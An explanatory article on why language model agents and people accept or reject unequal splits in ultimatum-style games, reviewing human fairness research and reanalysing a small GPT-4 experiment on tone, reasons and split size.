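# Fairness or Politeness: Why Language Model Agents Accept or Reject Unequal Outcomes

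## What could lead a language model to accept an unequal split?

Language model agents are programs that use a large language model, a system trained on text to generate text, to make decisions or take actions. Developers now connect these agents to one another, and the agents sometimes have to divide something, such as money, computing time or a budget of tokens. One agent proposes a split and another accepts or rejects it. Researchers who study these decisions borrow from experimental economists, who have measured people's responses to unequal offers for decades, and from organisational psychologists, who study what employees consider fair.

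Suppose two agents, A and B, have ten tokens to divide for a shared project. Agent A writes that it is taking six, that B gets four and that there will be no debate. Agent B rejects the offer. Agent A then proposes the same split in a message that opens with "Dear Agent B, I hope this message finds you well" and explains that A will be handling a wider range of tasks. This time Agent B accepts. The curt message is invented, but the courteous one comes from an experiment in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025), where the model in B's role accepted offers of this kind in three out of five runs when the task was collaborative.

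The division was the same in both messages, so the number of tokens can't explain why Agent B's answer changed. A changed both the manner of the message and the reason in it, and either could be responsible. So could chance, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, and the same message can be accepted on one run and rejected on the next. If Agent B accepted half the time whatever A wrote, a rejection followed by an acceptance would occur in one pair of messages out of four.

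### The ultimatum game

Economists study this kind of choice with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a split of a fixed sum. If the responder accepts, both receive the proposed shares; otherwise, both get nothing. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first experiments in 1982.

Proposers usually offer much more than they would if both players cared only about money. In that case, the responder would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who foresaw this would offer next to nothing. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) collects results from several countries and reports that 71 percent of offers gave the responder between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, while fewer than 4 percent gave less than 20 percent. Responders frequently rejected low offers, and did so more often as the share fell. An offer of four tokens out of ten is therefore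 ordinary by human standards, though at the lower end of the usual range.

Researchers put a language model in the responder's place by writing the rules into a prompt. In the prompt printed in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), another participant holds 100 tokens "which have real monetary value" and has offered the model some of them. The model picks Accept or Reject, and if it rejects the offer, both get 0. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, calls tools and keeps track of its state. They observe that most studies of strategic games have used plain models with a script for a prompt, without tools or added reasoning.

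In the ultimatum game, a rejection leaves both players with nothing, so a purely self-interested player would accept. In Binkyte's task, the printed instructions for Agent B require it to accept or reject but don't specify what it receives if it rejects, so it is unclear what a purely self-interested answer would be.

Still, a rejection is not always a mistake, even when a model plays on someone else's behalf. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants did not consider a model's rejection on a person's behalf less appropriate than the person's own rejection.

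### Four kinds of fairness

Employees judge whether a decision was fair as well as whether it was good for them, and hundreds of studies have found that the two judgements differ. *Organizational Justice* (Colquitt, 2012) reviews this research and divides fairness into four kinds. In a 2001 study with two separate samples, Colquitt found that four dimensions fitted people's questionnaire answers better than one, two or three.

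Distributive fairness is the fairness of how much each party gets. Whether it is fair to give six tokens to A and four to B depends on which of several competing norms is applied. Under equity, what each party receives should be proportional to what it puts in, so the split is fair if A does six tasks and B does four, because both get one token per task. Under equality, each should get five. Under a norm of need, the agent with the greater shortage would get more.

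Procedural fairness is the fairness of the process used to reach a decision. A split is fairer in this sense if B could make its case before A decided, or if A applies the same rule each time.

Interpersonal fairness means respectful and courteous treatment while someone communicates a decision. "Dear Agent B" shows it and "no debate" does not.

Informational fairness means giving an honest and adequate explanation. Agent A does this by truthfully stating that it has six of the ten tasks and that each task uses one token. Psychologists group interpersonal and informational fairness as interactional fairness.

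These kinds of fairness are defined separately but tend to occur together. In the surveys Colquitt reviews, ratings of interpersonal and informational fairness typically correlate in the .60s, so people who report respectful treatment also tend to report good explanations. The courteous message to Agent B likewise combines respect with an explanation.

Politeness is narrower than any of these. It is a feature of wording that can vary while the payoffs, the procedure and the truth of the reasons stay fixed. Agent A might write "I have six of the ten tasks, so I am taking six tokens", or add "Thank you for your work on this, Agent B" before it. The second version is more polite, but it gives B the same tokens and the same reason, and no more say in the split. A polite message can also give a false reason. In practice the features are easy to confuse. "No debate", for example, is rude, but it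 also denies the other party a hearing, which is a matter of procedure. The definition leaves open whether courtesy is itself part of justice.

### A formula for disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a way to calculate when a person who dislikes unequal outcomes will reject an offer. For a responder who gets less than the proposer, the value of accepting is

U = own − α(other − own)

"Own" is the responder's payoff and "other" is the proposer's. α (alpha), which is zero or more, measures inequality aversion, or how much each token of disadvantage counts against the offer. The full formula also has a term for a player who gets more than the other, but that term is zero in this case.

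If the responder rejects, both players get nothing and there is no gap between them, so U is zero. The responder accepts when U is above zero. For a 6:4 split:

U = 4 − α(6 − 4) = 4 − 2α

This is positive as long as α is below 2. For a 7:3 split:

U = 3 − α(7 − 3) = 3 − 4α

This is positive only when α is below 0.75. Moving one token from the responder to the proposer cuts the highest tolerable α by more than half, because the offer shrinks while the gap doubles.

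Another way to read these thresholds is to compare what each player loses when the responder rejects an offer. At 6:4, the responder loses four tokens and the proposer loses six, so the proposer loses 1.5 tokens for each one the responder gives up. A responder with α above 2 is willing to make that trade. At 7:3, the proposer loses about 2.3 tokens for each one the responder gives up, and a much milder dislike of inequality is enough to justify a rejection.

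The formula also gives the responder's minimum acceptable share of the total, α/(1 + 2α). This share rises toward one half as α increases but never reaches it, so a responder who follows the formula never rejects an equal split, however rude the proposer is.

To fit the experimental results, Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population of four types. Applying the thresholds to each type gives these predictions:

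| Assumed share of people | α | Minimum acceptable share | 6:4 offer | 7:3 offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | any positive amount | accept | accept |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1/4 | accept | accept |
| 30% | 1 | 1/3 | accept | reject |
| 10% | 4 | 4/9 | reject | reject |

Under these assumptions, nine people in ten accept 6:4 and six in ten accept 7:3. The percentages are rough, and the economists chose them to be consistent with ultimatum results, so agreement with those results is not an independent test.

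The formula does not include the wording of the offer, so a responder with a fixed α gives the same answer to a curt message and a courteous one. A message could still matter through two things that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, the reference point and intentions. They use an equal split as the reference point for fairness because laboratory subjects arrive as equals and get their roles at random. If A does more of the work, six tokens to four may be the fair outcome, leaving no unfair gap for α to multiply. A courteous message might also persuade a human responder that the proposer means well. In a model that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 1993, people reward kind intentions and punish hostile ones. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter, but they did not model them explicitly because they wanted to keep the mathematics manageable.

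*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) applies the same formula to Google's Gemma-7B, which played the ultimatum game with sums from 2 to 10, repeating each configuration 100 times. The model accepted almost any positive offer, and the paper estimates its α at about 0.45, against 0.6 to 1.0 for people. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the model's behaviour, because an α of 0.45 implies rejecting anything under about 24 percent, while a responder that accepts one unit out of ten must have an α of 0.125 or less. The small sums may be part of the explanation, since one unit out of three is already a third. Because α only summarises a pattern of choices, a low value is equally consistent with a responder that tolerates inequality and one that accepts whatever anyone proposes.

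### Seven explanations of an acceptance

Payoff maximisation is the simplest explanation. A responder that maximises its own payoff accepts four tokens because rejecting them would leave it with none, and it would accept one token for the same reason. Some models come close to this. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models for the lowest share they would accept, and the average for GPT-5 mini was 0.23 percent. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found a similar default in choices between a sure sum and a gamble. Models that reason in writing before they answer maximise expected gains when the task contains no explicit instructions.

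Alternatively, the offer may meet the agent's fairness standard. An agent whose choices follow the formula with an α of 1 accepts 6:4 because the inequality is tolerable, but it would reject 7:3. An agent that applies equity accepts 6:4 if A does 60 percent of the work. Some standards are too strict to allow a 6:4 split. Mistral 7B's average minimum in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment was 46.7 percent, more than the 40 percent that Agent B would get.

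A model might also accept an unequal split because the other agent gave a sound reason. If so, its answer should change if the reason were false or irrelevant. Agent A claimed a wider range of tasks, and the instructions that Binkyte prints for Agent B contain no facts for checking such a claim. A model might respond in the same way to an empty reason, which is phrased as a justification but gives no ground for the request, such as "I should have six tokens because I need to have six."

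Polite wording could lead a language model to accept an unequal split even when the offer gives no reason for it. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and in that text people probably agree to polite requests more often than to rude ones. A model could reproduce this association without comparing the two shares.

A general tendency to agree could also lead a model to accept an unequal split. Companies turn a text predictor into an assistant through post-training, often using people's ratings of its answers, and Araujo and Uhlig suspect that this step over-corrects some models towards politeness. Their evidence comes from proposers that gave away more than half of the sum, but the same politeness could make a responder accept every offer. Such a tendency cannot have been strong in Binkyte's experiment, where the model accepted only 3 of the 40 offers at 6:4.

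The instructions in a prompt may also produce the model's answer. Binkyte's prompt told Agent B to assess how clear the justification was and how respectful the tone was before deciding. A model that follows this instruction will give weight to tone, whether or not it would have done so otherwise. Psychologists call this a demand effect, meaning a response that arises because the instructions signal what the experimenter wants participants to attend to. Tak and colleagues give the example of a model prompted to feel fear. Its written reasoning includes the observation that the expected values favour the gamble, but the model declines on the grounds that the user wants it to show fear. Instructions can also make acceptance more likely. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), multiple studies have found that models reject low offers unless the researchers explicitly instruct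 them to act as purely rational maximisers.

Finally, a model may be recalling what human subjects did in the ultimatum game, a standard experiment with a large published literature. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the same problem with psychological tests of whether a model can track another person's beliefs. The classic tests and their answers are widely available online, and models scored much lower after small changes that altered a test's logic but left its surface intact. Araujo and Uhlig call such recall "Parrot Mode" and conclude from the models' stated rationales that it plays little to no role. Those rationales are weak evidence, since Araujo and Uhlig also warn that a model's rationale does not reliably show how it arrived at an offer.

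### Why an acceptance cannot decide between them

The explanations can be compared by what each predicts for the two messages to Agent B, assuming a rejection leaves both agents with nothing.

| Explanation | Curt 6:4 offer, no reason | Courteous 6:4 offer with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximisation | accept | accept |
| A fairness standard that 6:4 meets | accept | accept |
| Response to a sound reason | reject | accept, if the reason is sound |
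| Response to courteous wording | reject | accept |
| General tendency to agree | accept | accept |
| Obedience to instructions to assess tone and justification | reject | accept |
| Recall of published experiments | depends on the experiment recalled | probably accept |

A responder that fits any row of the table could accept the courteous offer. An observer who sees only that acceptance cannot tell whether the responder applied a standard of justice, preferred four tokens to none, or accepts every offer.

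A changed answer is more informative, provided it recurs over many runs. It is evidence against a pure payoff maximiser, a responder with a fixed α and an equal split as its reference point, and a responder that always agrees, because all three should respond the same way to both messages. It does not show how much of the change came from the reason and how much from the courtesy, and the instructions could have produced either effect.

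A model's own explanation does not establish why it accepted a split. In one of the runs that ended in acceptance, the model in Binkyte's experiment wrote that the proposal was fair given the tasks Agent A would be undertaking. It could have written this whether it had weighed those tasks or had reacted only to the greeting "Dear Agent B".

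## How do people react when an unfair offer comes with a polite message?

People sometimes accept a low offer more often when it comes with a polite message, and sometimes reject it more often. Researchers call an explanation, excuse or apology for an unwelcome outcome a social account. Most research on social accounts concerns employees who learn of a pay freeze or a layoff, but a few experimenters have added one to an offer in the ultimatum game. In that game, responders who take offence have to give up money to show it.

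In *When Social Accounts Backfire*, Skarlicki, Folger and Gee (2004) gave participants a low offer with a polite message, an apology or no message. Those who received either message considered the outcome less fair, accepted it less often and punished the other party more than those who received only the offer.

The reason seems to be suspicion. Skarlicki and colleagues found that perceived manipulative intent mediated both effects, which means that participants reacted worse to the messages largely because they thought the sender was trying to manipulate them. This finding is weaker evidence than the comparison between messages, since people already angry about an offer may also be quicker to suspect whoever made it. Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005), in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, point out that the messages had no substantive content. A recipient who gets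 courtesy but no explanation has to guess why the proposer wrote, and an obvious guess is that the proposer wants to get away with a low offer.

### A message that reduced rejections

Hack and Lammers (2008), in *When Social Accounts Work*, suspected that courtesy had backfired because it came without information. They ran an ultimatum game with 108 final-year students at three German high schools. The proposer had six euros to divide and could offer only 5:1, 3:3 or 1:5, with the proposer's share first. One group played without messages, while responders in the other could ask the proposer for a message before the offer.

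The responders stated in advance whether they would accept each of the three splits, which economists call the strategy method. The researchers therefore learned how every responder would answer a 5:1 offer, even though most proposers offered 3:3.

| Rejections | No message | With message |
|---|---|---|
| 5:1, women | 12 of 20 (60.0%) | 5 of 33 (15.2%) |
| 5:1, men | 11 of 32 (34.4%) | 5 of 20 (25.0%) |
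| 5:1, all | 23 of 52 (44.2%) | 10 of 53 (18.9%) |
| 3:3, all | 1 of 52 (1.9%) | 2 of 53 (3.8%) |

A gap this large between the groups would arise by chance about one time in 200. Hack and Lammers left out three students who never received the message they had asked for, but even if all three had rejected the 5:1 offer, the rejection rate with a message would have been only 23 percent.

The group with messages contained many more women. This does not explain the fall in rejections, because women without a message were the most likely to reject. If both groups had had the same proportion of women as the group with messages, the rejection rate without messages would have risen to about 50 percent. Most of the fall came from women. The difference among men was nine percentage points, but there were so few men that this could easily be chance. The evidence that women and men reacted differently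 is only suggestive.

Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the value of accepting one euro while the proposer keeps five is

U = 1 − α(5 − 1) = 1 − 4α

so a responder accepts only if α is below 0.25, with or without a message. The four types of people that Fehr and Schmidt assumed would produce a rejection rate of 70 percent, well above what either group did. Hack and Lammers suggest that the strategy method lowers rejections, because people who answer for every possible offer decide more coolly than people who have just received a bad one.

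Students who got the message also judged the 5:1 split a little less unfair. On a scale from 1 (definitely fair) to 4 (not fair at all), the average rating was 2.66 with the message and 3.08 without it.

It is hard to tell which part of the message was responsible. The researchers wrote it and picked it from several drafts because 15 students in a pre-test found it the most sincere and authentic. The proposer opens with a friendly greeting, then admits to being undecided and finding one of the offers tempting. The proposer adds, "I guess I would accept every offer to earn at least something," and ends by reminding the responder that the responder will probably be the proposer in the next game.

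This text gives no reason why the proposer should get five of the six euros. Much of it argues that the student should accept because one euro is better than none, and a student could find that convincing without considering the split fair or noticing the greeting. The reminder that they would switch roles may have had its own effect, since an unequal split is easier to tolerate for someone who will soon get to propose one. Both groups knew about the switch from the start, but only one was reminded of it just before deciding.

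The responders had also asked for the message. Hack and Lammers added this step to make the message seem less manipulative, and about 85 percent of those who received it said it was not manipulative. But being able to ask for a message also gave the responders a small say in the procedure, which can make a decision seem fairer. The researchers found no difference in how responsible these students felt for the division. This makes it less likely that feeling responsible explains their reactions, though having a say could matter in other ways.

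The two experiments differ in what the message said, who started the exchange and how sincere the message seemed. Courtesy may help when people think it is sincere and hurt when they suspect a motive, but a need for some information or a liking for being consulted would explain the results equally well.

### When accounts help

Workplace research gives some support to both sincerity and information. Bobocel and Zdaniuk review different ways of accounting for an outcome. Someone who makes an excuse admits that the outcome is bad but denies responsibility for it. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but argues that the outcome is not so bad, as Agent A does by pointing to its wider range of tasks. Someone who apologizes admits that the outcome is bad and accepts responsibility.

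Shaw, Wild and Colquitt combined 54 independent samples in a 2003 meta-analysis and found that excuses and justifications were associated with more favourable reactions, and the association was stronger for excuses. Bobocel and Zdaniuk stress that an explanation has this effect only if the recipient finds it adequate and sincere. A poor explanation can be worse than none. In a 1996 study by Bobocel and Farrell, observers who read an inadequate excuse for a company's diversity policy thought the policy less fair than observers who read no explanation.

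In laboratory and workplace experiments, Jerald Greenberg found that explanations worked better when they were detailed and when the speaker showed concern for the listener. The two effects added up, so showing concern helped even when the explanation was already detailed.

An explanation may also help because it shows the recipient what the proposer intended. De Cremer, van Dijk and Pillutla (2010), in *Explaining Unfair Offers in Ultimatum Games and their Effects on Trust*, tested this with an offer of 40 chips out of 100, the same proportions as the offer to Agent B. Each chip was worth ten cents to the proposer and could be worth ten or fifteen cents to the participant. At fifteen cents, the participant's 40 chips would pay six euros, the same as the proposer's 60. A proposer who did not know what the participant's chips were worth could therefore have offered 60:40 while trying to be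 fair.

The participants learned that their chips were worth only ten cents. The researchers then told some of them that the proposer knew this, some that the proposer did not, and some that it was uncertain whether the proposer knew. In a first experiment with 125 students, those left uncertain wanted an explanation most. They averaged 4.42 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.77 for those told that the proposer knew and 3.66 for those told that the proposer did not.

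In a second experiment, 130 students received one of two short emails after the same offer. In one, the proposer apologised and promised to try to do better next time. In the other, the proposer denied having bad intentions and took no responsibility. Students then rated how trustworthy and respectable the proposer was, again out of seven.

| What the proposer knew about the value | After an apology | After a denial |
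|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 4.60 | 3.44 |
| Knew | 4.34 | 3.72 |
| Did not know | 4.25 | 4.39 |

Only the difference in the uncertain condition was statistically significant. Ratings after an apology hardly changed across conditions, while ratings after a denial varied by almost a full point. This suggests that the denial lowered ratings more than the apology raised them, but confirming it would require a group that received no email.

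The apology did not make the offer seem fair. Students rated the fairness of the 60:40 split at 3.53 out of seven on average, below the midpoint, and De Cremer and colleagues report that the type of email made no difference to this rating. The test statistic they print for that comparison is probably a misprint, because it does not fit its p-value and is identical to the one for trust. People can evidently trust a proposer more after an apology and still consider the offer unfair. The experiment ended before anyone accepted or rejected the offer, so it does not show whether greater trust would have led to more acceptances.

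Van Dijke and de Cremer (2011), in *When social accounts promote acceptance of unfair ultimatum offers*, studied acceptance in two experiments. People who react to uncertainty with a lot of stress were more likely to accept an unfair offer after an apology, while those who react with little stress were more likely to accept after a denial. Both patterns appeared only when the proposer had high power. Averaging over everyone could cancel out these opposite reactions and make the wording of the message seem not to matter.

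*Walk the Talk* (Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues, 2025) found that people gave some credit for an apology but more for an offer to repair the damage. In the first of its three studies, 100 people each read 16 stories in which someone of high status, such as a politician or a chief executive, did something prejudiced. The researchers varied separately whether the person apologised and whether they offered reparation, such as back pay for an underpaid technician. An apology raised the rated quality of the response by 0.87 points on average, and reparation raised it by 1.30. The apology added about 1.3 points when there was no reparation but only about 0.45 when there was. In an ultimatum game, the equivalent of reparation is a better offer, although these readers were judging somebody else's injury and had no money at stake.

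### The same split with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, changed the meaning of an offer without using a message. The proposer could offer 8:2 or one alternative, which varied. Offering 8:2 when 5:5 is available means turning down an equal split, while a proposer with no other option has done nothing wrong.

In one experiment, responders rejected the same offer more often if the proposer could have made a friendlier one, according to the summary in *A Theory of Reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006). Hack and Lammers cite a 44 percent rejection rate from that experiment. The rate was almost the same in their own study when the offer came without a message and the proposer could have offered 3:3.

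A responder with a fixed α cannot behave like this. The value of accepting 8:2 is 2 − 6α, whatever else was on offer. Rabin's model of intentions does allow for the alternatives. Fehr and Schmidt's later handbook chapter, *Experimental Evidence and New Theories*, gives Rabin's measure of how kind one player is to another, which for a responder who accepts comes to

kindness = (payoff given − fair payoff) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

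The fair payoff is halfway between the highest and lowest amounts that the proposer could have given. If the alternative to 8:2 is 5:5, the fair payoff is 3.5 and the kindness of offering 8:2 is (2 − 3.5)/(5 − 2), or −0.5, so the offer is unkind. If the alternative is to keep all ten tokens, the fair payoff is 1 and the kindness is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0), or +0.5, so the same offer is kind. If the proposer has no choice, Rabin sets kindness to zero.

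Falk and Fischbacher report that people reward and punish the first player's move much less when chance determines it, but that most still do so to some extent. Responders who cared only about kindness and money would instead accept any positive amount from a proposer who had no choice. From a further experiment, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) conclude that a model has to include both intentions and the distribution of payoffs to fit what people do.

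A responder can compare a polite message with the offers the proposer could have made. The game fixes those alternatives, whereas any proposer can write a warm message without giving up any money. An apology for an 8:2 split is believable if the proposer had no other option, but it invites the suspicion that Skarlicki and colleagues found if the proposer passed up 5:5.

### Requests with an empty reason

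Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, suspected that people often don't think about what a message implies, unlike the recipients described so far. An experimenter in a university library in New York approached 120 adults who were about to use the copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". A third group heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", which is why anyone uses a copying machine.

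The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script for small requests and accept any reason, but pay attention to what the reason says when agreeing would take some effort.

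The result became famous in a simplified form, as proof that the word "because" makes people comply. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) re-examined the original table and found that it supports little. With small and large favours combined, 37.5 percent of people agreed without a reason, 50 percent with the empty reason and 62.5 percent with the real one. The empty reason therefore added 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of 11 points. The gain for small favours alone looks more convincing, at 33 points with a standard error of 14, but it is one of many comparisons the researchers could have chosen. The claim that empty reasons help more with small favours than with large ones rests on a difference of 33 points with a standard error of 19.

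*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), a partial replication that also took place at copying machines, did not find the effect. In its first study, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the reason was feeling really sick. Both requests contain "because", so people must have taken in the reason that followed. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result, although their conditions and wording were not exactly the same. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the popular one. The original data are too noisy to show when each happens.

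In a less well-known test of politeness from the 1978 paper, Langer and colleagues mailed a pointless questionnaire to 40 physicians and 40 people from the Manhattan telephone directory. The cover letter either politely asked for its return or demanded it, and either ended with thanks and a signature or did not. When the letter made a polite request and ended with thanks and a signature, 7 of 10 physicians returned the questionnaire, compared with 2 of 10 people from the directory. Overall, 15 of 40 people responded to a request and 13 of 38 to a demand, so there is no sign that asking politely helped. The researchers thought physicians were responding to the kind of letter they were used to, but groups of ten are too small to establish this.

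Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a proposal that could explain why some recipients consider an explanation carefully and others do not. People who are able and motivated to think about the explanation should respond to the quality of its arguments, and others should respond to cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise or concern. If so, an empty reason should work best on a responder who has little to lose. The proposal still needed testing when they wrote.

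### What the direction of the effect can reveal

If courtesy makes a responder reject more low offers, the responder is probably treating it as evidence about the proposer's motives, as people apparently did in the experiment by Skarlicki and colleagues. People who care about fairness may punish a polite message because they think it is meant to make them accept less than they should get. A responder that agrees to everything, or has merely learned to say yes to polite requests, would not reject more offers because of courtesy.

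If a polite message makes people more likely to accept an unfair offer, the reason is hard to identify. They may trust the proposer more, find an argument in the message convincing, or just like good manners. A fall in acceptances doesn't prove that they care about fairness either, because someone who distrusts all friendly strangers would also reject a polite offer of an equal split. It would be stronger evidence of a concern for fairness if politeness reduced acceptance of low offers but not of equal ones.

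Sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't by itself show that a language model responds to fairness less than people do. People can respond to wording and still care about the split. After reading the friendly message, Hack and Lammers's students still rejected 5:1 offers five times as often as 3:3 offers.

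## What happened when tone, reasons and the split were varied separately?

Hack and Lammers tested their message as a whole, so their experiment can't show which part of it worked. In a factorial design, a researcher tests every combination of the factors being varied and can then estimate the effect of each one separately. The only factorial experiment on tone, reasons and the split in offers between language model agents appears to be by Binkyte, a researcher at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. She describes it as a pilot study for a method of auditing how agents communicate.

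Both agents ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Agent A wrote a proposal for dividing ten tokens, and Agent B accepted or rejected it. Four things varied:

- the tone of the proposal, respectful or dismissive
- the reason, clear or vague
- the framing of the task, collaborative (the agents share a goal) or competitive (each tries to maximise its own gain)
- the split, which was 5:5, 6:4 or 7:3, with A's share first

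This makes 24 conditions. Binkyte ran each of them five times, for a total of 120 runs.

GPT-4 wrote the proposals, following instructions for each condition. For an equal split with neither courtesy nor a reason, the instructions to Agent A included "Be dismissive and controlling. Do not justify your proposal." Agent A then announced that each of them would get five tokens and added, "End of discussion."

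Agent B's instructions for the competitive version describe a negotiation in which both agents want to maximise their gain but have to justify it properly. Agent B had to assess "clarity of justification, and respectful tone" and decide "based on perceived fairness". It also filled in an evaluation card, rating the respectfulness of the message and the quality of the explanation from 1 to 5, commenting on both and giving the main reason for its decision. The ratings follow the questionnaires that Colquitt developed for employees.

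Binkyte concludes that tone and the quality of the justification significantly affect whether agents accept the same outcome, and sometimes outweigh the fairness of the split. She also concludes that respect matters more when the agents collaborate and clear reasoning matters more when they compete.

### How often Agent B accepted

The preprint of the study lists the results for every condition. This table combines the two framings:

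| Agent A's message | 5:5 | 6:4 | 7:3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful, clear reason | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Respectful, vague reason | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Dismissive, clear or vague reason | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All messages | 33 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The split affected Agent B's decisions far more than tone or reasons did. A program that accepted every equal split and rejected everything else, without reading the messages, would have made the same decision as Agent B in 110 of the 120 runs.

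Agent B accepted an unequal split in 3 of the 20 runs where the message was courteous and gave a clear reason. All 3 had a 6:4 split and the collaborative framing. It never accepted an unequal split in the 20 runs with courtesy but no clear reason, or in the 20 with a clear reason but no courtesy. The article describes these results slightly more loosely, saying that Agent B accepted 6:4 "primarily" when the message was respectful and gave a clear reason, and that it "almost always" rejected 7:3. In the preprint's results, Agent B accepted 6:4 only in that condition and never accepted 7:3.

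With equal splits, Agent B accepted all 20 respectful proposals but only 13 of the 20 dismissive ones. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't account for the seven rejections.

### How much 120 runs can establish

The evidence that a courteous, reasoned message can persuade an agent to accept an unequal split comes from five runs. Agent B accepted three of the five collaborative 6:4 offers that were respectful and gave a clear reason. When the reason was vague, it accepted none of five.

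Suppose the reason made no difference and Agent B was going to accept three of these ten offers anyway. The probability that all three would fall among the five with a clear reason is

5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/12

The probability that all three would fall in the other group is the same, so chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, one time in six. This result (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.17) is too weak to show that the reason mattered. Removing the courtesy instead of the reason also reduced acceptances from three to none, so the evidence that courtesy mattered is equally weak.

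A broader comparison is more favourable to Binkyte. Agent B accepted 3 of the 10 offers at 6:4 that had both courtesy and a clear reason, and none of the other 30. If the combination made no difference, all three acceptances would fall in that group only about one time in 80, so this is some evidence that it helped. But the other 30 lacked courtesy, a clear reason or both, so the comparison doesn't show whether both were necessary.

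The true acceptance rates behind the zeros could also be above zero. If Agent B's true acceptance rate for courteous unequal offers without a clear reason were 14 percent, it would still reject all 20 offers about one time in 20. The three acceptances in five are compatible with a true rate between about 15 and 95 percent.

The evidence that rudeness makes Agent B less likely to accept equal offers is stronger. Agent B accepted all 20 respectful equal offers but only 13 of the 20 dismissive ones. If every run were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in 100. The runs weren't entirely independent, because some of Agent A's messages appear under both framings, and two such messages account for four of the seven rejections. If the two framings had shared all their messages, there would be only ten distinct equal offers in each tone. Agent B would have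 rejected five of the dismissive ones at least once and none of the respectful ones, which would happen by chance about one time in 30.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that a dismissive message can lead agents to reject a fair offer than that a courteous message can lead them to accept an unfair one. The published article reports no significance test for either effect.

Agent A's messages and Agent B's reactions both varied by chance from run to run. Three acceptances in five could therefore mean that three messages were convincing and two were not, or that Agent B was close to undecided about all five. The ratings fit the second possibility better, because Agent B gave all five messages the same score for respect and the same score for explanation.

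### What the instructions asked Agent B to notice

Agent B had been told to look at the tone and the justification, so it isn't surprising that it mentioned them. Binkyte acknowledges that the instructions highlighted both, but points out that they did not limit Agent B to them. She presented fairness as a flexible concept and left the model to weigh manner, reasons and outcome. This makes the instructions less restrictive, but it doesn't remove the demand effect, because they name tone and justification but not the size of the shares.

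The evaluation card probably added to the effect. In the example Binkyte prints, Agent B first rates the tone, comments on it and quotes a disrespectful phrase. It then rates the explanation, describes a better one, and finally accepts or rejects the offer. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so the criticism Agent B has already written can influence its decision.

Asking a model to write a rationale before it decides can change the decision. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared models' choices with and without this request in an experiment on affordable housing. The request changed from one-fifth to more than one-third of the choices the study focused on, and the direction of the change depended on the model.

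A demand effect could therefore explain why Agent B rejected some rude equal splits and why courtesy had so little effect without a clear reason. A model told to look for a clear justification has grounds to reject any vague proposal, however polite. A responder without that instruction might accept the same offers more often.

The effect of the split is harder to explain in this way. Neither the printed instructions nor the card includes a direction to assess the shares, yet the shares decided most of the outcomes. The competitive instructions mention maximising gain, which gives Agent B a reason to hold out for more. But in the collaborative framing, where the agents share a goal, Agent B still accepted 18 of 20 equal splits and only 3 of 20 offers at 6:4. Of the 17 offers it rejected at 6:4, 15 lacked courtesy, a clear reason or both, so the instructions gave it grounds to refuse them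 regardless of the shares. However, it usually accepted equal splits with the same shortcomings.

Agent B tended to rate the explanation lower when the split was less equal. Binkyte suggests that unequal splits call for stronger explanations, but Agent B's objection to the split may have lowered its opinion of the explanation. If so, the rating doesn't measure the explanation alone, and a link between low ratings and rejections is weak evidence of what caused either.

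### What a rejection cost

The prompt printed in Binkyte's paper describes "a resource split proposal in a negotiation" and doesn't mention any loss from rejecting it. In most negotiations, turning down a proposal leads to another proposal.

Agent B may have understood a rejection as a request to try again. The card's request for a better explanation encourages this reading. When Agent B rejected a rude 5:5 offer, it may have been asking for the same five tokens with a politer message. That is much easier than giving up five tokens to punish an insult.

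For the same reason, we can't compare the rejection rates directly with the human ones. Agent B rejected 37 of 40 offers at 6:4, while under Fehr and Schmidt's four types, one person in ten would reject such an offer. If Agent B lost nothing by rejecting, this difference doesn't show how much it would sacrifice to avoid inequality.

### Did the messages differ only in tone and reasons?

In the dismissive condition, Agent A was instructed to be controlling as well as rude. It wrote that they were doing things its way and closed the discussion. Like "no debate", this denies the other agent a say in the decision as well as being rude. An agent could reject such an offer because it objects to being overruled, even if it doesn't mind rude language.

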